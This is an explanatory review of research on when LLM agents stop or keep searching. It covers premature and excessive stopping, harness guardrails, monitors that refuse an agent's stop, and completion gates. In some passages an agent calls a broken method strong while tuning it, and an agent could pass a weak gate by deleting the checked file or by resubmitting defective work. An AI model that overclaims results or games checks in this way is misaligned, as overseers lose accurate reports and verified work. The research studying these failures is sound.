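None of the sales techniques involves a false statement about a product. If an agent decides after the first page that its search is finished, whoever orders the results can therefore steer it without lying. The same would apply to a search engine or a company's document index. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes agents that fail to search further after a misleading result, even with generous budgets. More searching had no downside for them in that experiment, so a sensible weighing of benefits and downsides can't explain why they stopped.

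In the large shop, a prompt telling GPT-5.6-Sol to search broadly and verify before buying raised its success rate only from zero to 13.3%, or two of 15 runs. An optional tool raised it to 66.7%. The agent could call the tool before buying to justify, from what it had seen in the shop, that its search was complete. In some runs, the model searched more widely even before calling the tool. Adding a fixed written record of the user's request raised the success rate to 80%.

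### Searching on after a source has failed

An agent can also search for too long, either because it misjudges its results or because it judges them correctly and keeps searching anyway. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to tell these two causes apart in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*.

In the experiment, an agent answers a question that depends on two paragraphs out of ten. It can take up to eight actions, each of which is a search, a keyword lookup, or finishing with an answer. The researchers make the source fail by replacing a result with a paragraph from another question. There are six conditions: the source works throughout, fails throughout, recovers after one, two or three failures, or breaks down from the third result on. An agent that always leaves at the first failure loses answers in some conditions, and one that never leaves wastes actions in others.

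To record judgements separately from actions, a program copies the conversation after each result and prompts the model in the copy to judge whether that result was useful. The one-word answer is never added to the real conversation, so it can't influence the agent's next action. In the unaided runs, the researchers collected these judgements afterwards by replaying the record.

Every model with recorded judgements called a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time. This wasn't just a tendency to say "useless", because when the models first retrieved a paragraph they needed, they called it useful 77–98% of the time, except for Qwen2.5-7B at 57%.

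These judgements hardly affected what the agents did. After judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B did so on 1 of 292, Llama-3.1-8B on 1 of 282, and the larger Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284. The rest of the time, they generally searched until the budget ran out.

Stopping would have improved the results. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one of them. When the program made it answer there, it got 114 right. For the three smaller models, answering at that point succeeded 15–17% of the time, while continuing succeeded at most 7% of the time.

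This comparison counts right answers but doesn't penalize wrong ones, so a model that answers from memory and is right 15% of the time loses nothing for the 85% it gets wrong. When a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, it is better for the model to stop and report that the source has failed, but the experiment doesn't offer that as a separate choice.

An agent might also continue because it expects the source to recover. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to estimate the chances of success, Qwen3-8B overrated continuing, but this can't explain every model's behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering.

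### Separating evidence from elapsed time

If the source fails from the start, useless results accumulate with every step, so an agent that always answers at the sixth action would seem to be responding to the evidence. The time-matched contrast avoids this by comparing two histories of the same length.

Suppose an agent has received five results. In history A, it judged all five useless. In history B, it judged the second one useful and the other four useless. The contrast is the probability of answering after A minus the probability of answering after B. This is how four hypothetical agents would score:

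| Agent | Answers after A | Answers after B | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers after five useless results in a row | 100% | 0% | +1.00 |
| Answers after the fifth result, whatever it was | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Waits for its last action | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Answers more often after finding something useful | 10% | 40% | −0.30 |

The published figures pool decisions made after three, four, five and six results. The first agent in the table would treat A and B alike after three or four results, so its pooled score would be closer to 1/3 than to 1.

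Without help, all four open models had negative contrasts, from −0.02 to −0.11. A negative contrast can be sensible, since an agent that has found something useful has more reason to answer, so a second analysis separated the effect of useful results from that of useless ones. For the three smaller models, each further useless result lowered the probability of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points, whereas a well-behaved agent should become more likely to answer.

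### Telling the agent more

Zhang and colleagues then changed what the agents knew:

- Permission: the prompt tells the agent that it may answer from its own knowledge.
- Budget: it also gives the limit of eight actions, shows how many remain, and explains that an unanswered question counts as wrong.
- Price: in addition to the budget, each search or lookup costs 0.05 points, and a right answer earns 1.
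- Written rule: along with the permission, the prompt tells the agent to answer after five useless results in a row.
- Running count: the agent sees its latest judgement and the number of useless results in a row, then weighs continuing against answering.
- Enforced rule: after five useless judgements in a row, the harness removes every action except answering.

Each cell gives the average success over the six conditions in per cent, followed by the contrast:

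| What changed | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.2 / −0.11 | 26.3 / −0.02 | 44.8 / −0.06 | 50.9 / −0.07 |
| Permission | 21.3 / −0.16 | 26.9 / −0.19 | 42.3 / −0.32 | 51.7 / +0.01 |
| Budget | 32.8 / −0.18 | 31.2 / −0.10 | 46.4 / −0.20 | 58.1 / 0.00 |
| Price | 32.6 / −0.18 | 31.7 / −0.17 | 45.8 / −0.19 | 57.5 / +0.09 |
| Written rule | 20.6 / −0.31 | 26.7 / +0.09 | 43.9 / −0.18 | 52.6 / +0.08 |
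| Running count | 36.0 / −0.24 | 26.6 / −0.14 | 42.6 / −0.15 | not run |
| Enforced rule | 23.7 / +0.33 | 32.8 / +0.37 | 47.4 / +0.33 | 57.2 / +0.33 |
| Budget and enforced rule | 37.5 / +0.21 | 33.7 / +0.27 | 47.8 / +0.20 | 57.8 / +0.19 |

Permission to stop hardly changed the success of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but it led Qwen3-8B to answer early regardless of what it had found. When the source would have recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of questions before seeing any real results.

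The budget raised every model's success by giving it a deadline. When the source was failing, the three smaller models gave 51–79% of their answers with their last allowed action. With a penalty for continuing, they still answered at the deadline, and their success was about the same as before. Only Qwen3-32B stopped partly in response to its own judgements.

If the agents simply didn't know when to stop, the written rule should have fixed the problem. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it in part, and the other two answered early regardless of their judgements. Giving the agents a running count didn't help them stop based on the evidence either. Qwen2.5-7B scored much higher with the count, but again by answering early whatever the evidence.

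The price had a different effect on Claude Haiku 4.5. On 200 questions, the model's success rose from 51.8% to 66.3%, more than the 61.1% it reached under the enforced rule. Its contrast was close to zero, so it was not stopping in response to the evidence. Part of its lead over the enforced rule may come from a fix for badly formatted actions that the earlier runs lacked. But this prompt was the best option for that model for someone who only wants right answers at a known price.

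### Doubling the budget

Judged by success alone, the budget prompt looks as good as the enforced rule for most models and is better for Qwen2.5-7B. The difference appears when the deadline changes. Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 16 actions instead of eight.

With the budget in the prompt, the three smaller models' median answer on a failing source moved from the 8th action to the 16th. Llama-3.1-8B's tool calls rose from 7.0 to 14.4 per question, but its success rate on that source stayed at 5–6%. Under the enforced rule, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B answered at the 6th action with either budget. Qwen3-32B's median answer moved only from the 6th action to the 7th, but it made 46% more tool calls without any gain.

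So a developer who gives an agent a larger budget to get better answers may only get more failed searches. The test is also a simple way to check whether an agent stops because of evidence, since it can be run without access to the model's judgements.

### Letting the harness apply the rule

The positive contrasts under the enforced rule follow from how it works, so only the rise in success is a discovery. When a source failed throughout, success rose from 2.7% to 26.7% for Qwen3-32B and from zero to 38.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. When the source worked or recovered, the rule did little harm in most tests. The models had lacked only the step of acting on a count.

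The rule worked about as well when a simple detector, rather than the model, judged the results. The detector called a result useless if it shared few words with the question, which worked partly because a paragraph about an unrelated topic is easy to recognize. When the wrong paragraphs were on the right topic, the open models' judgements were less accurate. They called 84–97% of these paragraphs useless, and the unaided agents answered after five such results on 2–23% of questions. Enforcing the rule still raised success with these paragraphs.

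Giving up after five failures suited this experiment because a failing source either recovered after at most three failures or never did. When Zhang and colleagues let a source recover only after five failures, the rule made Qwen3-8B give up just before the good results arrived, and its success rate on that source fell from 41.0% to 19.7%. A fixed limit would therefore need tuning for each source.

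In a further test, the prompt offered the agent a second search tool that always worked but was slower and more expensive. When the main source failed throughout, Qwen3-32B had switched by the fourth action on 95% of questions and Qwen3-8B on 73%, but Qwen2.5-7B on only 49% and Llama-3.1-8B on 17%. The two Qwen3 models usually switched at the first useless result, which is reasonable when switching has so little downside. No unaided model became noticeably more likely to switch as useless results accumulated.

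Zhang and colleagues repeated the main tests on 300 new questions, and all 19 predictions they had fixed in advance held. Claude Sonnet 5 partly departed from the general pattern. Its per-step judgements were missing for most conditions, so they compared a source that failed from the start with one that failed from the third result. At the same step, Claude Sonnet 5 was 12 percentage points more likely to answer when the source had failed from the start. It answered 69 of 100 questions on a failing source without help. Even so, it ran out of budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule took effect, and the rule raised its success on that source from 40% to 51%.

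Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest model in the study, ran on only 100 questions. Its result gives some reason to expect that newer models will more often base the decision to stop on evidence, but the sample is too small to show how much of the problem remains.

### Abandoning runs the model expects to fail

A model can also keep searching because it is overconfident about its next step rather than its current answer. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on machine-learning research, describes a run in which the agent, after changing its code or starting a job, repeatedly predicted better results without testing whether the method worked at all. At one point it called its system strong when the average score was about 17, against 3,395 for the baseline. It blamed poor results on settings or training time and kept tuning a broken method.

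If a model can tell that a run will fail, a program could end the run at that point. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested this with five models on box-pushing puzzles, document search, programming tasks and simulated warehouse management. They recorded complete runs, then replayed them and, at each turn, asked the same model how much more budget it would need, allowing "impossible" as a reply. The stopping policy ends a run at the first "impossible".

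| Model | Failed runs stopped | Tokens saved on failed runs | "Impossible" at points in runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 140 of 306 | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

The policy lowered overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether the saved tokens justify that loss depends on how much a success is worth. Suppose 40 of 100 equally long runs fail, and the policy saves half of their tokens but loses three successes. It saves as many tokens as 20 runs use, or about seven runs for each lost success, so it is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than the tokens for those seven runs.

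The savings also depend heavily on the task. They were largest in the warehouse and programming tasks, and close to zero in document search, where runs are short. In document search, three of the five models scored zero at detecting failure and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 5.6%. The warehouse result is partly due to the test's design. The researchers created impossible cases by drawing targets and limits at random until the recorded run missed them, and some of these targets and limits were probably impossible to meet from the start.

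Models were generally slow to recognize failure. In runs that failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found the same pattern in stated confidence, which was a poor indicator of failure early in a long task but became informative near the end. Results were similar across three ways of asking for confidence. In every combination of model and task, the models in Lin and colleagues' tests also underestimated the budget they still needed more often than they overestimated it, which would give them little reason to stop.

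### How one model makes both errors

The expected gain from another round depends on how likely the current answer is to be wrong and how likely the search is to fix it. Optimism about the answer can make the estimated gain too low, while optimism about the search can make it too high. The table again uses a penalty of 0.05 per round.

| | Model has a plausible answer | Model has almost nothing |
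|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is right, estimated / true | 95% / 60% | 10% / 10% |
| Chance that another round repairs a wrong answer, estimated / true | 30% / 30% | 30% / 2% |
| Gain from another round, estimated / true | 0.015 / 0.12 | 0.27 / 0.018 |
| What the model does | Stops | Continues |
| What it should do | Continue | Stop |

The model overestimates its answer in the first column and its search in the second. Correcting its confidence in the answer would fix only the first error.

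Both errors occur in the same models. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) examined scientific questions that require several linked pieces of evidence. It counted a run as too short if the model stopped before retrieving enough evidence, and as too long if the model kept searching after it had enough. Accuracy averaged 61.5% in runs that were too short. GPT-5 tended to stop early on questions with three or four links, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom stopped early and sometimes searched a little too long.

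Qwen2.5-7B shows both errors on a single source. When every result in Zhang and colleagues' experiment was useless, it answered 156 of 300 questions, typically after only one result. Once it had seen five useless results in a row, it almost never stopped, answering 3 of 122. Answering early lowered its success when the source would have recovered. Its success rate was 16.0% after a single failure, compared with 42.7% when the source worked throughout. Stating the budget raised the rate to 40.7%. The enforced rule barely helped in that condition because it can't act before the fifth result.

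The table's explanation only partly fits these figures. It depends on the model comparing gain with cost, but Llama-3.1-8B mostly continued even when answering was the better choice by its own estimates. Better estimates alone would not have been enough to correct that model's decisions.

Making a model more or less willing to stop can reduce one error while increasing the other. Qwen3-32B answered 97% of questions on a failing source with its reasoning mode on, compared with 11% with it off. But when the source recovered after two failures, turning reasoning on raised the share of questions it answered before seeing any real result from 2% to 47%.

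Training can also make a model too slow to stop. In SeekBench, agents trained by reinforcement learning gave fewer premature answers than the untrained model but more often failed to answer when they had good evidence. *SAAS* (2026) attributes excessive searching to rewards that depend only on the final answer. Searching often improves that answer, and the reward does not distinguish necessary searches from useless ones. During training, the paper's measure of continued searching after the model had enough information rose to about 50%.

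## Limits in code around the model's decision

The rule that made agents answer after five useless results took the stopping decision away from the model at that point. In a milder design, the model still decides, but a program restricts its options or checks its decision before acting on it.

### What BRED's model reads and chooses

BRED, the controller in *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research*, runs machine-learning research in up to ten rounds. In each round, the model makes one decision, other components turn it into three to five candidate programs and test them, and the harness records the scores. A candidate replaces the best solution so far, called the Champion, only if it beats the Champion's score, so a bad decision can waste a round but can't lose an earlier result.

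The model chooses one of four actions:

- start a new line from the original baseline
- extend the Champion with a new mechanism, using published papers
- refine the Champion without adding a mechanism
- stop and deliver the Champion

The model also writes a goal of at most 40 words for the round. Before deciding, it reads the baseline score, a short description of the Champion and its likely weakness, one line on every earlier round, and full details of the last five. The prompt also includes the number of rounds left, the number of consecutive extensions without improvement, and a survey of published methods with their scores. The log records what each round tried and its score, but not the reason for the score, so later rounds don't rely on a wrong explanation of a noisy result.

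### The guardrails

After the model replies, the code checks its action against four rules:

- Until there is a Champion, every round must start from the baseline.
- In the last 30% of rounds, the model may only refine or stop. With ten rounds, this covers rounds 8 to 10.
- Before those closing rounds, if three extensions in a row have brought no progress, the code turns a fourth into a new line.
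- Also before the closing rounds, the code refuses a stop if the Champion improved in either of the last two rounds.

When the code overrides an action, it also replaces the model's goal with a fixed instruction. The limit on extensions guards against staying on a path too long, and the refusal guards against stopping while the search is still making gains. Both depend on recorded scores, not the model's confidence.

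The prompt includes much of what the code enforces. It describes the closing rounds, suggests starting a new line after about two failed extensions, and tells the model to explore or refine in the earlier rounds. The code therefore matters only when the model ignores the prompt or interprets it too loosely.

### A run on image classification

One run trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 categories. The table shows which actions the four rules allowed in each round, what the model chose, and the best accuracy among that round's candidates.

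| Round | Allowed by the code | Chosen | Best accuracy | New Champion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New line, stop | New line | 82.20% | Yes |
| 2 | New line, extend, refine | Extend | 83.57% | Yes |
| 3 | New line, extend, refine | Extend | 83.91% | Yes |
| 4 | New line, extend, refine | Extend | 83.39% | No |
| 5 | New line, extend, refine | New line | 81.62% | No |
| 6 | All four | New line | 80.51% | No |
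| 7 | All four | New line | 82.05% | No |
| 8 | Refine, stop | Refine | 84.29% | Yes |
| 9 | Refine, stop | Refine | 84.24% | No |
| 10 | Refine, stop | Refine | 84.63% | Yes |

The model had all four actions available in only two rounds, and both times it started a new line that did worse than the Champion. The last 0.72 points of accuracy came after the closing rule excluded new lines. The rule may have caused that gain, because the model could have refined the Champion in rounds 5 to 7 and didn't, but the model might have started refining it in round 8 anyway.

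A run on SST-2, which tests whether a model can classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, followed a similar pattern. Three rounds of exploration produced no improvement, and then a refinement in round 8 raised accuracy from 94.95% to 95.07%. If those scores come from the standard validation set of 872 sentences, the refinement led to only one more correct classification.

The limit on extensions didn't take effect in any of the four published runs, because none had three failed extensions in a row. The run records don't mark overridden actions, so it's unclear from them whether the code ever refused a stop. All three stops that occurred were in the closing rounds, where the refusal rule doesn't apply. No run was done without the guardrails, so their effect is unknown.

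### How much history the model needs

The published ablation varies how much the model reads before it decides. It covers CIFAR-100 and ETTh1, a forecasting task on which the baseline's error is 0.4382.

| What the model reads | ETTh1 error | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 0.4299 | 83.71% |
| The last round only | 0.4244 | 84.01% |
| The Champion and the full log | 0.4172 | 84.63% |

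Results improve with more history on both tasks, but the comparison doesn't isolate the value of reading the log. Without history, every round also restarts from the baseline, so the search can't build on its best solution. A version that kept the Champion's code but hid the log would separate these effects. However, the component that generates ideas reads the full log in every setting, which may have narrowed the gaps between settings.

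The paper doesn't state the number of runs per setting, but it gives one first success per setting on ETTh1, in round 1, 2 or 4, which suggests a single run each. The three settings are identical in round 1 because there is no history to read. In that round, the run that would later see only the last round beat the baseline's error of 0.4382, while the best candidate in the full-history run had an error of 0.4608. That difference of more than 0.022 can only be chance, and it exceeds the final gap of 0.0127 between no history and full history. The best result of ten rounds should vary less than the best of one, but single runs aren't enough to measure how much less.

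All the runs used the same controller model, deepseek-v4-pro. A model that used the log less effectively might gain less from it or depend more on the guardrails.

### Reopening a search that the agent has ended

BRED's refusal rule needs only a list of scores, while *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) uses a second model to judge whether a search may end. The paper's agent tries to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. A monitoring program starts the agent, waits for finished result files, and sends a summary to the judging model. After the judge gives a recommendation, the monitor can correct the agent or restart its work. Only the monitor can record the run as finished, so the agent's final report doesn't end it.

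In two logged runs, the monitor refused to let the agent stop. In one, it rejected a result that looked finished and made the agent try combinations it had skipped. That run ended with the original baseline as its answer. In the other, the agent tried to stop at a candidate whose score was within noise of the baseline, and the monitor made it keep working.

These cases show that an outside program can make an agent continue, but they don't show that continuing improves the answer. The first refusal produced no better model, and Srinivasan and Paragiri report no gain from the second. They call their scope narrow and leave open how often the loop changes an outcome. One of their strongest candidates came from a run without the loop.

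In their clearest result, the judge rejected the higher-scoring of two candidates because it lowered accuracy in boreal forests by 0.086, compared with only 0.004 for the other. The candidates' overall scores were 0.6774 and 0.6767, a difference within noise. This happened in a single certified run.

The agent and the judge both use GPT-5.5, so they may share errors. Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that the judge has no stake in a candidate it didn't produce. But in Song's experiment, using a separate conversation did little to improve Claude's reviews of its own work. The judge's advantage may instead come from the instruction to examine each region.

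### Proposing a stop and certifying a result

When a model reports that it has nothing more to try, the program doesn't have to treat the result as good enough. *An LLM-Orchestrated Agent for Directional-Coupler Design* (Biswas, De and Islam, 2026) describes an agent that keeps these two judgments separate. It designs an optical component with two parallel channels that exchange light, and the goal is to send half of the light to each output. Qwen 2.5 7B proposes the gap between the channels, and physics programs simulate the result.

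A run can end in four ways:

- the design passes a convergence test in code
- the search reaches its step limit
- the code detects that the error is oscillating or overshooting
- the model declines to propose another gap

If the model declines to continue, the code still decides which design to return. The model "never certifies a design as converged", so an overconfident model can end the search early but can't label a poor design as finished. In one of the paper's two example runs, the search reached the limit after ten steps and fell back on the best feasible design. In the other, the model declined to continue after four steps. Neither run passed the convergence test, so they show how the fallback works but not how well the model chooses when to stop.

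*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) applies the same split to experiments on spacecraft control. On each turn, the model must either propose an experiment or request a stop, and a stop request must pass a justification gate. After the search ends, a separate audit repeats the best configuration with new random seeds, compares the gain with the normal variation between seeds, and removes the model's changes one at a time to see which matter. The search can accept gains that may not hold up, because no result counts until it passes the audit.

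*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for the split. In its setup, an agent can finish only by submitting a certificate that lists each required answer, the tool results behind it and the calculation that produced it. A program checks that those results exist and concern the right subject and dates, then repeats the calculation. If any check fails, the agent has to continue.

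Liu compared this verifier with an existing controller and with a language model that read the full record. Half of the runs started with the necessary evidence in place and half with some of it missing:

| Who decides whether the agent may finish | Stopped without support, of 66 incomplete starts | Wrongly told to continue, of 66 complete starts | Supported answers, of 132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 40 | 0 | 92 |
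| Language model reading the full record | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Certificate verifier | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The language model made fewer premature stops than the controller but made many agents continue after they had finished. The verifier made neither error. It eliminated all 40 premature stops but produced only five more supported answers than the controller. Refusing a bad stop doesn't make the agent able to find what is missing, and each run allowed only four decisions and three more tool calls. The verifier also used about 4,650 more tokens per run than the controller.

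The tasks suited the verifier because they were artificial questions about small databases, with the required answers and permitted calculations listed in advance. An open-ended research question has no such list for a program to check against.

### When the check itself is wrong

A faulty check can be worse than none, because it makes bad work look verified. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) examines its own catalogue of agent loops, in which a program called a gate decides whether each task is done. It reports 47 gates that could accept work they should have rejected, all in code that had already passed review. Some gates passed when the thing they checked was missing, so an agent could succeed by deleting the file. Another gate, meant to catch invented legal citations, searched only for sources on a known list, so it never examined citations to unknown ones.

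After repairs, the gates rejected all 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work, but this test used the same defects that had guided the repairs. When Bhardwaj and colleagues introduced new kinds of damage, the gates accepted 23.3% of the damaged work.

A program that keeps sending an agent back increases this risk, because each new submission gives a weak gate another chance to pass defective work. Suppose an agent submits three defective versions, each with an independent 23.3% chance of passing. The probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.767³, or about 55%. A real gate's errors won't be independent, since it will reject an identical submission every time, but an agent that keeps changing its work may eventually submit a defective version that passes.

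Gates also block good work. *Goal-Autopilot* (2026) describes a model that was too slow to satisfy its gates on any of seven tasks, though a separate check would have accepted the partial result on three of them. A weaker model wrote plans with wrong filenames and missing requirements, then satisfied the gates in those plans. The program enforced these gates correctly, but they didn't match the goal.

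BRED's closing rule could also block useful extensions. In the ETTh1 run, the first three rounds failed to beat the baseline, and the fourth produced a Champion with an error of 0.4226. Three extensions then lowered the error to 0.4172. If the same Champion had appeared in round 7, the closing rule would have prohibited all three extensions, because it depends on the round number regardless of whether a promising line has just begun.

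### Thresholds that force a stop or another search

A rule can respond to the evidence instead of the round number. Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, score the usefulness of each search while they train a model to answer questions:

utility = 0.5 × novelty + 0.5 × effectiveness

Novelty is 1 minus the average similarity between the new passages and the closest ones from earlier searches. Effectiveness measures how much the new evidence raises the average log-probability the model assigns to the correct answer's tokens. A rise of 0.3 or less counts as 0, a rise of 3.0 or more counts as 1, and values in between scale linearly.

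Two rules use this utility:

- If it stays below 0.2 for two searches in a row, the program tells the model to stop searching.
- If the model tries to answer after two searches with a utility of at least 0.3, and its score for the correct answer is still −2.0 or lower, the program tells it to search once more.

A score of −2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token. Here is one example of each rule:

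| Search | Novelty | Rise in score | Effectiveness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, first of two | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Case A, second of two | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Case B, first of two | 0.4 | 1.65 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Case B, second of two | 0.3 | 1.11 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

In case A, the program ends the search. In case B, if the model tries to answer with a score of −2.5, it must search again.

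The rules assume that the next search will be about as useful as the last two, so they stop too early when two useless searches come just before the one that would find the missing fact. New but irrelevant passages can also prevent a stop, because a novelty of 0.4 brings the utility to 0.2 even if the evidence doesn't help at all. How often this happens depends on the program that measures similarity.

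These rules apply only during training because they depend on the correct answer. The program uses them in 90% of practice runs at first, then in 50%, 20% and finally none. The finished model searches without them, so the training aims to teach it when to stop.

With a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the method answered an average of 41.1% of questions correctly across seven datasets, compared with 32.8% for the same training without any control. The stopping rules aren't responsible for the whole gain, because the full method also controls how much of each passage the model sees. Removing only the rules for stopping and continuing lowered the average to 37.4%, calculated from the seven scores (the paper prints 38.0%). The ablation also includes a row for no control, but its seven scores exactly match those of two versions of another system, Search-R1. That row may not come from a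 separate run, so the 32.8% is the safer comparison.

Xiong and colleagues also tested whether the trained model stopped at the right time. When they forced one more search after it had decided to answer, accuracy fell from 53.3% to 51.8% on Natural Questions, where one fact is often enough, and from 40.2% to 38.1% on HotpotQA, which needs several. This suggests that the model wasn't generally stopping too early, and that forcing an extra search on every question hurts accuracy. Removing the last search lowered accuracy much more, to 40.1% and 29.4%. This result is less informative because the model averaged only 1.6 searches on Natural Questions, so removing one often leaves no evidence.

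The same thresholds worked for all seven datasets, and changing them moderately made little difference. This suggests that not every task needs its own settings, but all seven datasets consist of short factual questions, and the main tests used one collection of Wikipedia passages and one search tool. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the five-result limit became harmful when the source took longer to recover. A threshold probably carries over between tasks only when their searches fail in similar ways.

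### Whether the rule or the model earns the success

A system with enforced limits can do well mainly because of its code rather than the model's judgement, as the optical-design agent did. Its design initially sent 79% of the light to the second output, against a target of 50%. The code then corrected the length of the channels without the model's involvement, and the delivered design sent 49.8%. For any workable gap, the code can calculate a length that gives the right split, so a poor choice of gap mainly affects the size of the component.

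The designers of a harness can be wrong about which rules matter. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested five harnesses with small models on 18 tasks that required the agent to produce files. Their harness, Mingbird, had the highest average score with each of the four models from 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. They built it around six checks that run before it accepts a model's claim to be finished. Yet switching off all six changed the average score by at most 0.117 on a scale from 0 to 1, and none of the changes was clearly different from zero. Removing a single rule that blocks repeated actions lowered the smallest model's average score by 0.411, and that model then produced no files in eight of the 18 tasks.

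The checks may matter more for models that can do the work but stop too soon. The smallest models often failed to produce anything, so a rule that kept them going helped more than a rule about when to finish. If Wang and Huang had not switched off the rules one at a time, they would probably have credited the checks.

BRED needs a similar test for its model. A short rule reproduces all ten of the model's actions in the CIFAR-100 run: start a new line, extend it as long as each extension helps, then start new lines until the closing rounds, and refine from there. If the rule also keeps starting new lines until there is a Champion, it matches eight of the nine decisions in the ETTh1 run, missing only the final stop. The rule fits the other two runs less well, and any rule written after seeing the results will look good. Still, the model's choice of action may add little, and its main contribution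 may be the goals it writes for each round. One way to test this is to have a program choose the actions by this rule while the model still writes the goals.

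## Replacing the spoken judgement with agreement, statistics or training

A program can take over the model's choices. If the search produces only text, the program can sample the model several times and base its choices on whether the samples agree. If the search produces scores, the program can apply a statistical rule to them. Developers can also train a model to make the choices, or have a coding agent write the rule.

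### Branching only when samples disagree

Tree search usually generates several next steps at every state, even where the next step is obvious. *Chain-in-Tree* (Li, 2025) adds a check before each expansion. If the check indicates that the next step is clear, the search takes only that step. Otherwise it branches as usual.

One version of the check samples several next steps, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

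score = samples in the largest group / all samples

By default, the search continues without branching if the score is at least 0.5. Suppose the model proposes four next steps from the state with 66, 33 and 52 and a target of 50. If three are 66 ÷ 33 and one is 66 − 33, the score is 0.75 and the search takes the division. These are all the ways four samples can divide:

| Sizes of the groups | Score | What the search does |
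|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | Continues |
| 3, 1 | 0.75 | Continues |
| 2, 2 | 0.50 | Continues |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.50 | Continues |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 | Branches |

With four samples, the default threshold therefore causes branching only when all four differ. Even an even split between two steps counts as agreement.

The program also has to decide which samples mean the same thing. In Countdown it can compare the resulting numbers, but for free text Li uses a language model to group the steps, either all at once or by comparing them in pairs. The model still makes a judgement, though a narrower one than whether a path is promising.

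The other version asks the model directly. It shows a single candidate step and requests a rating from 1 (optional) to 4 (must come next). The table compares the versions when added to a Tree of Thoughts search, with Qwen3-32B in every role and 100 problems from each benchmark:

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K time saved | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree search | 98% | – | 87% | – |
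| Agreement, groups listed at once | 96% | 16% | 89% | 33% |
| Agreement, steps compared in pairs | 96% | 44% | 84% | 71% |
| Direct question | 97% | 77% | 86% | 78% |
| One written solution, no search | 96% | 57% | 79% | 92% |

Asking the model directly saved the most time of the three checks, mainly because it needs only one sample, while the agreement check has to generate several even when one is enough. The differences in accuracy are too small to rank the checks. GSM8K is also a poor test of branching, since a single solution did almost as well as the full search.

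Li tested 14 combinations of models, search methods and benchmarks. The direct question cut total running time by 40% to 82% in all 14. Agreement was less consistent. Listing the groups at once made the proposing model do more work than the ordinary search in four combinations, and comparing pairs did so in one. These increases came from a minority of problems, which had unusually deep or wide search trees.

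Asking the model directly depends on having a competent judge. When LLaMA3-8B judged its own steps in the Tree of Thoughts search, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 39% to 27%. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, it was 36%. Agreement also depended on which model grouped the steps. Its two versions scored 35% and 30% with LLaMA, and 38% and 39% with Qwen.

In a small test on BlocksWorld, a set of block-stacking puzzles, Li raised the threshold to 0.99, so a single differing sample triggered branching. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, full search solved five of ten puzzles, asking the model directly solved four, and agreement solved two, the same as an agent without search. Ten puzzles are too few to rank the methods. But agreement cut the cost by 81%, so the samples were often unanimous even though most runs failed.

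### Agreement on final answers

A program can also check for agreement once, before any tree search begins. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models*, call their system SEAG. It first has the model write ten complete solutions and measures how much the answers vary:

H = −Σ q(y) log q(y)

Here q(y) is the share of solutions that give the answer y, and H is the entropy. With logarithms to base 2, ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, an 8–2 split has 0.72, a 5–3–2 split has 1.49, and ten different answers have 3.32. The program returns the most common answer if the entropy is at or below a set threshold, and otherwise starts a tree search.

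The search merges steps that a small separate language model identifies as equivalent, and applies the PUCT formula to the merged groups. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on 400 problems from GSM8K and 400 science questions from ARC:

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Model calls | ARC accuracy | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 76.2% | 1 | 81.8% | 1 |
| Majority of ten solutions | 84.5% | 10 | 82.3% | 10 |
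| Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search | 82.5% | 128 | 81.2% | 197 |
| Tree search with merged steps | 85.0% | 83 | 83.0% | 96 |
| Full SEAG | 86.0% | 42 | 84.8% | 46 |

The majority vote beat ordinary tree search on both benchmarks with less than a tenth of the calls, so it is the baseline SEAG should be compared with. Across three models and both benchmarks, SEAG scored only 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points higher than the vote and made 27 to 111 calls per problem instead of ten. Still, SEAG beat its own tree search in all six comparisons, which suggests that searching further after the answers agree doesn't help much.

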